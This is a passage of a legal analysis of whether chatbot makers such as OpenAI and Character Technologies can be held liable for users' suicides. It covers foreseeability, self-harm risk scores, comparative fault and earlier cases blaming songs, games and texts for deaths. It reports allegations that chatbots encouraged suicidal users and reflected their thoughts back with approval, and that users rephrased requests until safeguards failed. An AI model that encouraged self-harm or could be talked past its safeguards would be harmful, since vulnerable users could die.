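In *McCarthy v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2026), a federal case over the same product, the Ninth Circuit revived the claims of two more families on March 12. The judges had heard argument in December 2024, put the case on hold the next day to wait for the state court, and taken it up again on the day of the *Scott* decision. According to Dechert, the federal trial judge had reasoned that a missing warning could not have caused the deaths of people who chose the product because it was dangerous. The appeals judges thought a jury might disagree, since one family alleges facts suggesting that a fuller warning would have deterred their daughter. The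 ruling is unpublished, so it binds no other court, and the judges expressed no view on whether the claims will succeed.

Neither decision makes Amazon liable. Halverson (2026), in *WA Supreme Court rules lawsuit against Amazon ‘suicide kits’ can proceed*, counted at least ten such suits since 2022. *Scott* has returned to the trial court in King County, where the families have to prove the facts that the justices assumed were true.

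Bexis (2026), who blogs about product liability from the defence side, objects to the result. He argues that the complaints themselves describe people who researched and planned their deaths and were "bound and determined" to carry them out, which he considers a clear superseding cause as a matter of law. His objection is persuasive if the rule rests on free choice, but it does not address the majority's point about foreseeability. The families also allege that all four sought help afterwards or otherwise showed that they wanted to live, so whether they were "determined" is a disputed fact.

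Alabama's highest court was more receptive to the defence. Fisher (2026) reported in Legal Newsline on December 3, 2026 that the court had ruled that a local company that once sold the same product could not be sued over the deaths of people who used it to kill themselves. A family's chances on this issue may therefore depend heavily on whose law applies, which is an open question for companies with users everywhere.

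The comparison between Amazon and OpenAI is also imperfect. The families in *Scott* say that the product had no legitimate use at home, whereas most people use ChatGPT for harmless things, so a jury might find suicide less foreseeable. But Amazon never talked with its customers about why they were buying, while a chatbot company may have months of messages in which the user explained how he felt.

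### What the company knew about its users, and about this one

Foreseeability can be general, when a company knows that some of its users are suicidal, or specific, when it knows or ought to know that a particular user is. The allegations in *Scott* are mostly general, since nobody claims that an Amazon employee knew the four buyers' intentions, but the justices still let the case proceed.

General foreseeability should be enough for a design claim. A company designs a model for everybody, so it has to consider the kinds of people who will use it. OpenAI has published estimates of how many users talk about suicide. But to claim that the company should have stepped in during one conversation, the family has to show that something in that conversation, such as an explicit message or a safety flag, should have prompted a response.

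A woman sued OpenAI in a Florida federal court over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn. The argument that it could not have known would be weaker in a suicide case where the user had told the chatbot he intended to kill himself.

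### Is a risk score knowledge?

Chatbot companies run software that scores messages for signs of self-harm, and the Raines allege that OpenAI's system flagged many of Adam's messages. Employees may never have looked at the scores, so whether the company "knew" anything is partly a legal question.

The law traditionally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work. Software is not an employee, so a score that nobody read does not count as the company's knowledge under this rule. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts examine what an AI system does and treat its predictive processing as a proxy for foresight, without treating the system as a person. This is meant to help courts trace responsibility to the people who built and deployed the system.

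Negligence law may not need anything so new. It covers what a reasonable company would have known as well as what this one did know, and a reasonable company would presumably make some use of warnings its own system was built to produce. *Washington Supreme Court Allows “Suicide Kit” Lawsuit Against Amazon to Proceed* (2026), by the digital rights group EPIC, describes a similar argument that the group made in court. EPIC argued that Amazon's close tracking of its customers contradicted its claim that it could not identify vulnerable ones. What people at the company actually knew matters more for punitive damages. In California, these generally require proof that an officer, director or managing agent of the company was personally involved in the wrongdoing or approved it, and a score that nobody read would not prove that.

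A score that the system calculated during the conversation can show that the company had notice, but one that an expert calculates for the trial, by running a newer filter over old messages, shows only that detection was possible.

Even a good filter produces mostly false alarms when the danger is rare. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 out of a million users are in immediate danger. The filter catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else, which is 9,999 people. Only 90 of the 10,089 flagged users, or about 0.9 per cent, are in danger. OpenAI could fairly say that it did not know from such a flag that a particular boy was about to die. But his risk was nearly 90 times the average, and reasonable care depends on how burdensome a precaution is as well as how likely the harm is. At 0.9 per cent, it would be hard to justify sending the police to every flagged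 user's home, but easy to justify switching to a more cautious model or ending a role-play about death.

The companies' best reply is that detection creates no duty to rescue. *Nally* supports them, because the pastors knew far more about Kenneth Nally than a filter reveals about any user. *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978) also supports them, because a California appeals court held that a psychiatrist had no duty to warn a patient's parents that she might kill herself. The companies can also argue on policy grounds that if every flag could become evidence against them, the easiest response would be to stop looking for signs of risk.

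The reply is sound, but it answers only the claim that the company failed to rescue the user. It does not excuse a company whose chatbot kept encouraging a user after the flag, because the family is then complaining about what the product did. A company that promises to respond to people in crisis may also take on a duty to do so with reasonable care, at least towards users who relied on the promise. The fear that companies will stop looking for signs of crisis is less persuasive, since a jury could find it careless to run a companion chatbot for teenagers without any detection.

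### Misuse and the terms of use

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reported that OpenAI's November 2025 answer to the Raines relied on risk factors that Adam had said predated his use of ChatGPT by several years. The company also blamed his misuse of the product, according to Kang (2025), in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*. It pointed to terms of use that require parental consent for users under 18 and forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. The family's lawyer replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in the very way OpenAI had programmed it to behave.

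Misuse is a complete defence in a California product case only if it was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it, and only if the jury treats it as the sole cause of the harm. A distressed teenager confiding in a chatbot that invites people to talk about anything is hardly extraordinary. The terms may even hurt OpenAI on this point, because forbidding a use shows that the company anticipated it. Amazon made a related argument in *Scott*, that it owed no duty because the danger was obvious and the buyers had misused the product. The Washington Supreme Court replied that misuse does not remove the duty, though Amazon may still raise it as a defence at trial.

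The terms are also weak as a contract against children, who can usually cancel agreements they made as minors. The company can more realistically use the terms as evidence that the user was partly at fault.

### Dividing the blame

Under comparative fault, the user's act can still reduce the award after a jury finds that the chatbot was a legal cause. Mungia argued that the old suicide rule therefore no longer has a purpose. The rule dates from a time when any fault by the victim defeated the claim entirely. Washington's legislature ended that system in 1973, and he saw no reason to keep it only for suicides.

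States differ in how the victim's share of the fault affects damages. The table shows what a family would recover on a negligence claim for a $10 million loss if the rest of the fault was the company's.

| User's share of fault | California, Washington | Florida | Georgia | Virginia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $9 million | $9 million | $9 million | nothing |
| 50% | $5 million | $5 million | nothing | nothing |
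| 60% | $4 million | nothing | nothing | nothing |

California and Washington reduce the damages by the user's share of the fault. Florida bars recovery if the user was more than half at fault, and Georgia bars it if the user was at least half at fault. Virginia is among the few places that keep the old rule, under which any contributing negligence defeats the claim. In Florida and Georgia, a juror's rough sense of whether the user was 49 or 51 per cent to blame can change the award by millions of dollars.

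Jurors judge children by a more lenient standard than adults. In California, they compare a teenager with a reasonably careful person of the same age, intelligence and experience, which should keep a 14-year-old's share of the fault low. Courts disagree about how much similar allowance to make for an adult whose illness had damaged his judgement. Some refuse to reduce the award when the defendant's duty was to prevent the self-harm, as New Jersey's Supreme Court did for a psychiatric patient in *Cowan v. Doering* (1988). In *Reeves v. Commissioner of Police* (2000), the House of Lords held the police liable for the suicide of a prisoner they knew to be at risk, but halved the damages because he had been of sound mind.

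Parents can share the blame too. A company may argue that they ignored warning signs or let a troubled child use a phone alone all night. In California, each defendant pays only its own percentage of the compensation for non-financial losses, such as the loss of a child's companionship. These losses are likely to make up most of the award when a teenager dies. If the jury assigns 30 per cent of the blame to the son, 10 per cent to his mother and 60 per cent to OpenAI, OpenAI pays 60 per cent of the compensation for those losses. The argument carries some risk for the defence, because jurors may resent a large company that blames a grieving mother.

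### Where jurors put the blame

Some jurors will want to blame the chatbot itself, but the law does not allow this because software cannot be a defendant or pay damages. To test what happens to that blame, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) recruited 199 Americans through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants, and trained them to recognise carelessness, but-for causation and foreseeability. Each participant then judged two of four invented accidents involving generative AI: a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of data.

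In the first of the experiment's three phases, participants divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system. In the second, they divided it again after learning that the AI could not legally bear any fault. In the third, they learned some of the rules for converting percentages of fault into payments, and a live calculator showed what each party would pay or receive.

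In the first phase, 36 per cent of the participants put some of the blame on the AI itself. When the AI was no longer an option, participants moved some of that blame to the victim or the user, rather than all of it to the company, in 27 to 73 per cent of the judgements that had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation. Learning the money rules seldom moved anyone across a threshold such as 50 per cent. When it did, the participants explained the change with a new argument about the facts and did not mention the rule or the money.

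None of the four scenarios involved a suicide, and the participants decided without hearing lawyers or debating with other jurors. People may be much less willing to blame a dead teenager than the victim of a telephone scam. The wide range also makes the size of the effect uncertain. Still, the finding should worry the families. The scenarios treated the victim and the user as separate people, but in a chatbot suicide they are the same person, so blame shifted from the AI to either one would reduce the same award.

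Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously, although they can still dispute causation and point to other people's fault. Nguyen and colleagues suggest a different remedy: making careless deployers and users of AI jointly liable, so that a victim can collect full damages from either. That would help someone defrauded by a stranger using an AI tool, because the company would have to cover the stranger's share. It would do little for the family of a user who died, because joint liability does not restore the damages a jury subtracts for the victim's own fault.

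## Earlier cases in which words were blamed for a death

Long before ChatGPT, parents sued over suicides that they blamed on songs, a magazine, a role-playing game and a television series, and almost all of them lost. Character Technologies relied on those defeats when it asked the judge to dismiss *Garcia*, and Calvert (2025), in *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?*, wrote that "a mountain of case-law precedent" supported the company. But most judges decided the earlier cases on free speech or foreseeability, and courts seldom ruled on whether the words had caused the death. A family can therefore lose the argument about precedent while factual causation remains undecided.

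### Songs

John McCollum was 19 and had a drinking problem and serious emotional troubles. In October 1984 he killed himself while listening to music by the rock singer Ozzy Osbourne through headphones. His family sued Osbourne and CBS Records, alleging that the song "Suicide Solution" presented suicide as the only way out. They also alleged that it contained half-hidden lyrics, sung at one and a half times normal speed, that urged listeners to kill themselves.

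The California Court of Appeal rejected the suit in *McCollum v. CBS, Inc.* (1988), mainly on First Amendment grounds. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), speech loses First Amendment protection as incitement only if the speaker intends it to produce imminent lawless action and it is likely to do so. The judges found no such intent, and nothing in the lyrics that amounted to a command. They applied the test to a civil claim because the fear of damages can silence artists as effectively as a criminal law.

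The family would have lost even without the First Amendment. The court required a very high degree of foreseeability because liability would have restricted artistic expression, and it thought neither Osbourne nor CBS had any reason to anticipate John's suicide. Osbourne had recorded the songs years earlier, so there was "no dynamic interaction with, or live importuning of, particular listeners". Families suing OpenAI can quote that phrase, because ChatGPT does interact with particular users.

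The factual link in *McCollum* was also weak. John had played "Suicide Solution" earlier that evening, but a different album was playing when he died. Even a jury that thought the song dangerous might have doubted that it caused his death.

The families in *Vance v. Judas Priest* did get a trial. In December 1985, Raymond Belknap and James Vance made a suicide pact in Nevada after smoking marijuana and listening to the band's album *Stained Class* (Fitzer, 2016, *Do Ozzy Osbourne and Judas Priest Contribute to the Market Place*). Belknap died that day and Vance about three years later. Their families claimed that one song contained the command "do it", too faint for a listener to notice. The judge ruled that the First Amendment does not protect subliminal messages, since a listener can't consider or reject words he doesn't know he is hearing.

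In August 1990, after a trial without a jury, the judge decided the case on the facts. He found that the supposed command was an accidental combination of sounds, that the research did not show that a subliminal message could make anyone do something so extreme, and that other things in the young men's lives explained what they did. The families had therefore proved neither general nor specific causation. One of CBS's lawyers told the Los Angeles Times (1990) that the company had spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on its defence.

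A federal court later rejected another suit by parents over "Suicide Solution". According to Open Casebook's *Willer v. Osbourne*, the judge found no evidence of a subliminal message and thought the lyrics were at most a philosophical reflection on suicide.

### A magazine, games and a television series

A family can convince a jury of causation and still lose, as in *Herceg v. Hustler* (1987). A 14-year-old boy died after apparently trying a dangerous sexual practice described in *Hustler* magazine. A jury awarded his mother $169,000, which means it accepted that the article had led to his death. The Fifth Circuit reversed the award, holding that the article was not incitement because it contained repeated warnings and did not urge anyone to try the practice. Courts have treated children's imitation of television stunts in the same way. Reason lists *Herceg* beside the case of an 11-year-old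 who partly blinded himself copying a stunt from *The Mickey Mouse Club*.

In *Watters v. TSR* (1990), Sheila Watters alleged that her son had become so absorbed in the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons that he lost touch with reality and killed himself. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the game's maker under Kentucky law, without ruling on free speech. It held that the company could not have foreseen the suicide and had no practical way of checking every player's mental condition, and that the suicide was a superseding cause. Her claim resembles those of families who say that a chatbot drew someone into a delusion. But a chatbot company, unlike the maker of a boxed game, receives everything the user types.

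The Sixth Circuit also relied on foreseeability in *James v. Meow Media* (2002). A 14-year-old had shot and killed three girls at his school in Kentucky, and their parents sued the makers of violent video games, a film and several pornographic websites. The judges thought his reaction was too unusual for the companies to have foreseen, and they treated his decision to shoot as a superseding cause. Millions of people had played the same games without killing anyone. Google or OpenAI could similarly argue that millions of people use its chatbot without harming themselves, but that argument is weaker if the company's software had flagged the particular user as a suicide risk.

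In *Wilson v. Midway* (2002), a mother alleged that the game *Mortal Kombat* had inspired another boy to stab her son to death. According to *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026), the federal court in Connecticut decided that the game was not a product for the purpose of product liability, because the harm came from its ideas. The mother had argued that an interactive game influences people more than a film does, but the judge did not think this removed the game's free-speech protection. The *Garcia* judge distinguished the case by allowing product claims only so far as they arose from defects in the app.

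The parents in *Estate of B.H. v. Netflix* (2022) tried to avoid the speech problem by blaming software. Their 15-year-old daughter killed herself in April 2017, within weeks of the release of *13 Reasons Why*, a drama about a girl's suicide. They alleged that Netflix had failed to give adequate warning and that its recommendation system had pushed the series towards vulnerable children. A federal judge in California dismissed the suit, reasoning that nobody would have objected to the recommendations if the series had been about something else. The family had cited research that found more suicides than expected among American children and teenagers in the month after the release, but the judge did not have to decide whether the series had caused them.

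The ruling is a useful precedent for Google, which makes a similar argument in its motion to dismiss *Gavalas*. It is less useful against a complaint about, for example, a failure to end a conversation, because such a complaint does not depend on the content of a creative work in the same way.

### What the Supreme Court said about studies

Defence lawyers will also quote *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. The state had offered psychological studies linking the games to aggression. In the Court's opinion, Justice Antonin Scalia dismissed nearly all of them as "based on correlation, not evidence of causation". He wrote that the studies at best connected violent entertainment with tiny effects, such as children making louder noises for a few minutes after playing.

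His description is a little unfair to the researchers. In some of the studies, they randomly assigned people to violent or non-violent games and then measured how loud a blast of noise each person chose to inflict on someone else. That kind of experiment can show that violent games cause people to choose louder blasts, but a court needs to know whether the games cause violence. A chatbot experiment would have the same limitation if it measured only a user's mood after ten minutes.

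In *Brown*, California had to show a direct causal link because it was trying to restrict speech, and the Court resolved uncertainty against the state. A family suing for damages faces a lower standard and has to show only that its account is more likely than not to be true. A judge could therefore find a body of research too weak to justify a law and still let an expert rely on it, alongside the user's own records, in an individual family's case. But if a family's only evidence is surveys showing that heavy users are more depressed, *Brown* suggests that a court may find it too weak.

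### When the plaintiffs won

In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station sent a disc jockey around the city in a conspicuous red car and announced where he was going next. The first listener to reach him won a prize. Two teenagers racing to catch him forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The driver's widow and children won at trial, and the California Supreme Court upheld the verdict, writing that the First Amendment does not allow the infliction of physical injury "merely because achieved by word, rather than act".

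The station had repeatedly urged its listeners, live on air, to do something dangerous, and they were very likely to do it. Factual cause was also unusually easy to prove. The teenagers were speeding to win the prize, and without the contest they would have had no reason to chase the car. The dead man had not chosen to take any risk, so no one could argue that his own decision broke the chain of causation.

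*Rice v. Paladin* (1997) concerned a manual for contract killers. Hauprich's *A Triple Homicide, a Book Publisher, and the First Amendment* recounts that a man followed the manual closely in murdering a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse, and that the victims' relatives sued the publisher for aiding and abetting him. The Fourth Circuit allowed the suit to go to trial, and Paladin settled in 1999. For the purposes of its motion, Paladin had conceded that it intended criminals to use the book and that the book had helped this killer, because it wanted a ruling that the First Amendment protected it regardless. A chatbot company is unlikely to concede as much, so *Rice* provides little guidance on how to prove either point.

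A suit over the film *Natural Born Killers* shows how much that concession mattered. *Law of Shock Torts* (Kunich, 2000) describes how two 18-year-olds watched the film repeatedly one night in 1995 while taking LSD, and left the next morning with a loaded revolver. One of them later shot a shop assistant in Louisiana. The shop assistant alleged that the film's makers had intended viewers to copy it, and an appeals court let her suit proceed on that basis in 1998. The suit failed a few years later because nobody could produce evidence of that intent.

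In *Tort Liability for Physical Injuries Allegedly Resulting from Media Speech*, Sims sorts these cases into instruction, exhortation and inspiration. Plaintiffs have done worst in inspiration cases, where a film or game allegedly gave someone an idea. They did better when a company urged people to do a particular thing, as in *Weirum*, or supplied detailed instructions and admitted its purpose, as in *Rice*. A long conversation with a chatbot may contain gloomy philosophy, direct encouragement and practical information. A family will have to say which of these contributed to the death, because a judge may treat the philosophy as protected speech but let the jury hear about the encouragement.

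### *Commonwealth v. Carter*

The closest precedent for a chatbot that writes to one vulnerable person is the criminal case against Michelle Carter, whose boyfriend, Conrad Roy, killed himself in Massachusetts in July 2014. He was 18 and she was 17. They lived in different towns and rarely met, so their relationship consisted mostly of text messages and calls. At first she urged him to get professional help. After he refused, she helped him plan his death, played down his worries about his family, scolded him for delaying and made him promise to go through with it.

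In 2016, before any trial, the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts ruled that prosecutors could charge Michelle Carter with involuntary manslaughter, which means causing a death by wanton or reckless conduct, over the suicide of Conrad Roy. Carter argued that words alone could not cause a suicide and that Roy had made his own decision. The court said that words can overcome a person's will to live, and that if Carter's had done so, Roy's final act was not an independent one that broke the chain of causation. It pointed to the constant pressure she had put on him, his fragile state and her "virtual" presence by phone while he was dying.

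Carter gave up her right to a jury, and Judge Lawrence Moniz convicted her in 2017. He found that her texts from June 30 to July 12 were reckless, but that prosecutors had not proved they caused Roy's death. During those weeks Roy himself had researched suicide, made preparations and begun the attempt, actions Moniz called "self-causation".

Roy then became frightened while on the phone with Carter and broke off the attempt, as he had broken off or sought rescue from earlier ones. According to Moniz, this ended the chain of self-causation. Carter knew how frightened and uncertain Roy was but told him to go back, and he did. She then listened without calling for help or telling him to stop. Moniz held that she had a duty to act because she had put him in danger.

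Under this reasoning, her knowledge of his frailty made her conduct reckless, because she understood the danger of what she was telling him to do. The texts that proved her knowledge also showed how much he depended on her, which made it easier to believe that a few words from her could determine what he did. But her knowledge alone didn't establish causation, so prosecutors still had to prove that she gave the instruction and that he obeyed it.

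Moniz also considered it irrelevant that Roy might have killed himself later. He cited an 1816 case in which a prisoner was accused of talking the man in the next cell into suicide. The man was due to be publicly executed about six hours later, but the loss of those hours still counted. This agrees with the civil rule that "the same harm" means a death at about the same time.

The high court upheld the conviction in *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019). The justices called legal causation in suicide "an incredibly complex inquiry" but thought the evidence sufficient. Moniz had never expressly found that Carter coerced Roy, but the justices held that his finding of causation "at that precise moment in time" included coercion, in the sense of overpowering Roy's will. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear Carter's appeal in January 2020, while she was serving a 15-month sentence, according to Local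 10's *Supreme Court rejects appeal in texting suicide case* (2020).

### The objections to Carter's conviction

No recording exists of the last two calls. Phone records show that each lasted more than 40 minutes, but the only evidence that Roy stopped and that Carter told him to go back is a text she sent a friend two months later, saying his death was her fault. Her lawyers argued in the *Michelle Carter Appeal Brief* that she was a troubled teenager who might have been dramatising or mistaken. They added that police had found Roy's phone tucked into his clothing, which they said suggested he was not on the phone with her when he died.

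Massachusetts does not allow a conviction based solely on an uncorroborated confession, but prosecutors need only some other evidence that the crime was real. The justices pointed to Roy's death, the earlier texts and the calls, and Moniz had also relied on photographs of the scene. That evidence fits Carter's account but does not show what she told Roy. Prosecutors themselves had argued that two days before the death she falsely told friends Roy was missing to get their attention. If she did, it is uncomfortable to rest the decisive fact on another of her messages to a friend.

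The defence also disputed how much influence Carter had over Roy. He was older, had a job and a car, and routinely refused her requests, including her pleas to get treatment, so perhaps he would have ignored her on the last night too. No expert testified that he would have survived if she had called for help. The high court avoided that problem by emphasising that her conviction also rested on her telling him to go back.

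Carter's conviction also made legal scholars uneasy. *The Puzzle of Inciting Suicide* (2019) concludes that prevailing causation doctrine seemed to require the conviction, even though it was unprecedented. Most state laws on the subject punish people who assist a suicide but not those who merely encourage one. The article describes this as a compromise between treating suicide as a free choice and treating it as involuntary.

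Massachusetts prosecutors soon used the same theory to charge Inyoung You, a former Boston College student, with manslaughter after her boyfriend, Alexander Urtula, died by suicide in May 2019. They alleged that she had sent him more than 47,000 text messages in the last two months of his life, many telling him to kill himself. She pleaded guilty in 2021 and received ten years' probation. Because of the plea, no court decided whether so many messages, without a single decisive command like the one in *Carter*, had caused his death.

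### Encouraging and assisting in Minnesota

William Melchert-Dinkel, a former nurse in Minnesota, looked for suicidal people online. He posed as a depressed young female nurse, won their trust, falsely promised to die too and urged them to kill themselves. Mark Drybrough, a 32-year-old Englishman, killed himself in 2005, and Nadia Kajouji, a 19-year-old student in Canada, killed herself in 2008. Minnesota law made it a crime to intentionally advise, encourage or assist a suicide. The trial judge convicted him of advising and encouraging both suicides.

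Minnesota's highest court reversed the convictions in *State of Minnesota v. William Francis Melchert-Dinkel* (2014). Prosecutors had argued that three exceptions to the First Amendment applied, but the court rejected all three. The exception for speech integral to a crime did not apply because suicide is not a crime in Minnesota, England or Canada. The incitement exception failed for the same reason, since it requires lawless action. The fraud exception failed because Melchert-Dinkel had gained nothing of material value from his lies.

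The court then asked whether the law was narrow enough to justify restricting protected speech to save lives. It struck out the words "advises" and "encourages" but kept "assists". The first two could cover someone who merely expressed support for suicide, which the court regarded as a viewpoint on a matter of public concern. A summary of a later case, Midpage's *State of Minnesota v. Final Exit*, explains that "assists" covers only help that is aimed at a specific person and gives that person what he needs to carry out the suicide. Words alone can count as such help if they are instructions. The one dissenting judge would have protected anyone whose involvement was limited to speech, according to Justia's *Minnesota Court Rules First Amendment Protects Encouraging Suicide* (2014).

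The distinction mattered when the case returned to the lower courts, which convicted Melchert-Dinkel again, this time of assisting Drybrough's suicide and attempting to assist Kajouji's. In *State of Minnesota v. William Francis Melchert-Dinkel* (2015), the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the first conviction and reversed the second. KROC News' *Appeals Court Splits In Minnesota Assisted Suicide Case* reported that he had given Drybrough detailed instructions but had given Kajouji no specific ones. The record of their conversation suggests that Kajouji did not take his advice, since she carried out the plan she had told him about although he repeatedly tried to talk her into a different one.

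The Minnesota and Massachusetts courts are hard to reconcile on free speech. Minnesota's judges called it circular to argue that speech is part of a crime when the speech is the crime. According to SCOTUSblog's *Carter v. Massachusetts* (2020), Carter's lawyers made much the same objection to the U.S. Supreme Court, since her words were the whole of the alleged manslaughter. The Massachusetts justices thought they were punishing her for causing a death, whatever means she used. On that view, proof of causation takes the speech outside the First Amendment, so a weak causal case also weakens the answer to the free-speech defence.

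### California's law against encouraging suicide

The ChatGPT plaintiffs who argue negligence per se rely on California Penal Code section 401, which makes it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage another person to commit suicide. Its wording covers the kind of encouragement that Minnesota's court protected, but California's courts read it narrowly. The state's Supreme Court held in *In re Joseph G.* (1983) that the statute applies only to direct aid with a specific suicide. In *In re Ryan N.* (2001), which Carter's lawyers quoted, an appeals court wrote that the crime requires "something more than mere verbal solicitation".

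John McCollum's family also relied on section 401. The Court of Appeal said the family had to show that Osbourne and CBS specifically intended John's suicide and directly participated in bringing it about. It was not enough that the defendants knew, or should have known, that some listeners were emotionally fragile.

Direct participation is the easier of these requirements for a plaintiff in a chatbot case to prove. A program that answers a user during the last hours of his life is much closer to the event than a record made years before, and a jury might well see detailed instructions as aid. Intent is much harder to prove because the chatbot is not a legal person and no employee was reading the conversation. OpenAI intended ChatGPT to be agreeable, but that is very different from intending a particular user to die. Evidence that the company knew of the danger and released the model anyway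 would support a finding of recklessness, but under *McCollum* even knowledge does not satisfy section 401.

Judge Schulman, who manages the coordinated cases, cannot ignore that decision, because California's trial courts must follow published rulings of the Court of Appeal. He could distinguish it, because the court limited its conclusion to artistic works that performers and companies distribute to the general public. Still, a family would be unwise to base its case on section 401 when an ordinary negligence claim does not require proof that anyone wanted the user to die.

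Under English law, a person who does something capable of encouraging or assisting suicide, and intends that effect, is guilty under the Suicide Act 1961, as amended, even if nobody attempts suicide. A conviction would therefore give a civil court good evidence of what the defendant intended, but no evidence that the words caused a death.

### How closely a chatbot resembles these speakers

Osbourne sang to everyone who bought the record, but a chatbot replying to a suicidal user addresses one person, as Carter did. Only that user receives the replies, so a court can hold the company responsible for them without restricting what anyone else may read or hear. The company will answer that it released one model to the public and addressed nobody in particular. That is true of the design, and a plaintiff who challenges the design has to accept it, but the messages that allegedly caused the harm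 were still written for one reader.

Unlike a song, a chatbot also responds to what the user types. This weakens the argument that won *Watters*, that the maker had no way of knowing who was vulnerable. But OpenAI can use this responsiveness to dispute causation. If a user steered the conversation towards death, rephrased his questions until the safeguards failed and rejected every suggestion of help, OpenAI can argue that the replies reflected his state of mind and did not create it. The families will say that the product is defective because it reflects a suicidal person's thoughts back to him with approval. Carter did more than reflect Roy's thoughts, because she plainly had wishes of her own and pressed them on him.

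Persistent messages help a family's case less than the family might expect. Moniz did not find that weeks of relentless messages had caused Roy's death. He convicted Carter because he believed that, within a few minutes, Roy had stopped, Carter had told him to go back, and he had gone. That sequence, together with Roy's history of abandoning attempts, is about as close as a suicide case can come to showing what would have happened otherwise. Some chatbot users may have hesitated in a similar way. If a conversation log shows a user drawing back, a reply urging him on and then a change of mind, his family will have better evidence than Carter's prosecutors, who had to rely on a later confession. Without such a moment, the family has to argue from months of accumulated influence, which Moniz thought insufficient and which was not tested in You's case because of her plea.

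Lack of intent is a smaller obstacle in civil cases than the older precedents suggest. Incitement and section 401 require intent, and Paladin conceded it. But RKO had to pay damages even though it did not want anyone to die, and even Carter's criminal conviction required only recklessness. A family does not have to prove intent if it can persuade the judge to treat its claim as one about a dangerous product, or about conduct like the radio contest. If the judge instead treats the AI's replies as protected speech, the family may have to prove intent, which no one at the company had.

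Prosecutors in *Carter* had to prove causation beyond a reasonable doubt, a much higher standard than the civil one. Moniz might therefore have thought that the earlier texts probably contributed to Roy's death and still have had to decline to blame them, so his refusal is weaker authority for OpenAI than it looks. The conviction shows that a judge can be sure that one person's words caused another's suicide, but not that the next judge would be, because the appeal court had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution and asked only whether a reasonable judge could have reached that verdict.

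## Whether chatbot output is a product or speech

A judge who treats a chatbot's replies as protected speech will probably not let a family collect damages for the ideas in them, but may still let the family sue over how the company built the app. The family then has to prove that a design feature caused the death, and that the same ideas would not have led to it under a safer design.

The U.S. Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982). Civil rights activists had organised a boycott of white-owned shops in Mississippi, and some supporters had used violence to enforce it. The state courts held the activists liable for all the business the shops had lost. The Supreme Court reversed because the First Amendment protected the speeches and peaceful picketing that had persuaded other customers to stay away. The merchants could recover only the losses that the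 violence had caused.

Under that approach, jurors in a chatbot case would compare the real conversation with one on a safer system that still expressed the same protected ideas. The ideas may also have contributed to the death, but the family would lose if the user would probably have died even after using the safer system. Meta made a version of this argument against a social media verdict, claiming that the plaintiff was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*.

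### The speech ruling in *Garcia*

The best-known decision on the question is Judge Anne Conway's May 21, 2025 order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred every claim because its users had a right to receive what the characters wrote. A defendant normally can't rely on other people's rights, but courts make exceptions for sellers. Conway cited a case in which a beer vendor challenged a law against selling beer to young men, and she held that Character Technologies could assert its users' rights in the same way.

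She then considered whether the output was speech at all. The company compared its characters to computer-controlled characters in video games and to people on social media, since courts have protected both media. Conway asked how the app resembled those media in the ways that had led courts to protect them. Games communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and music, and a social media company can express something by how it selects and arranges other people's posts. She wrote that Character Technologies had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech".

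Megan Garcia's lawyers wanted the company to show that someone had intended to convey a message. The company objected that this requirement comes from cases about conduct, such as flag burning, and does not apply to words. Judge Conway agreed that it comes from those cases, but she reasoned that courts ask whether conduct is expressive to see whether it resembles speech, so speech must itself be expressive.

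Conway drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurring opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies could remove or rank posts. The majority regarded those choices as expressive, but it did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Barrett agreed that a company expresses itself when it writes an algorithm to carry out its own decision to exclude a message. She was less sure about a company that tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and lets a language model decide what is hateful, because then a human might not have made the expressive choice. Conway thought Character.AI's output seemed closer to the second case, and she was "not prepared" to hold that it was speech "at this stage".

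Barrett's opinion is weak support for that conclusion. No other justice joined it, and she raises questions about software that removes people's posts but doesn't discuss software that writes. The answer to her question might also differ for another company. OpenAI publishes a long document, the Model Spec, on how its models should behave, including how they should respond to users who mention suicide. OpenAI could offer it as evidence of human expressive choice, but the document would also be evidence that OpenAI controls the behaviour the families complain about.

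The law professor Goldman objects in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that stringing words together is the definition of speech, and that Conway should have asked who was speaking. He thinks the company helped cause the confusion by relying on its users' right to receive the text. That let it avoid admitting that it had published the text, an admission that could hurt it in a defamation case. But it also gave up its strongest argument, that companies have speech rights of their own.

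### A product, but only in part

Conway's ruling on product liability was also qualified. Character Technologies argued that its app was a service. Conway noted that courts generally do not treat ideas, words or images as products, citing *Wilson v. Midway* and the other game cases. But a Florida trial court had treated Lyft's app as a product in *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022). The plaintiff in that case claimed that the app had distracted a driver and caused a crash. That injury came from how the app worked rather than from any idea in it.

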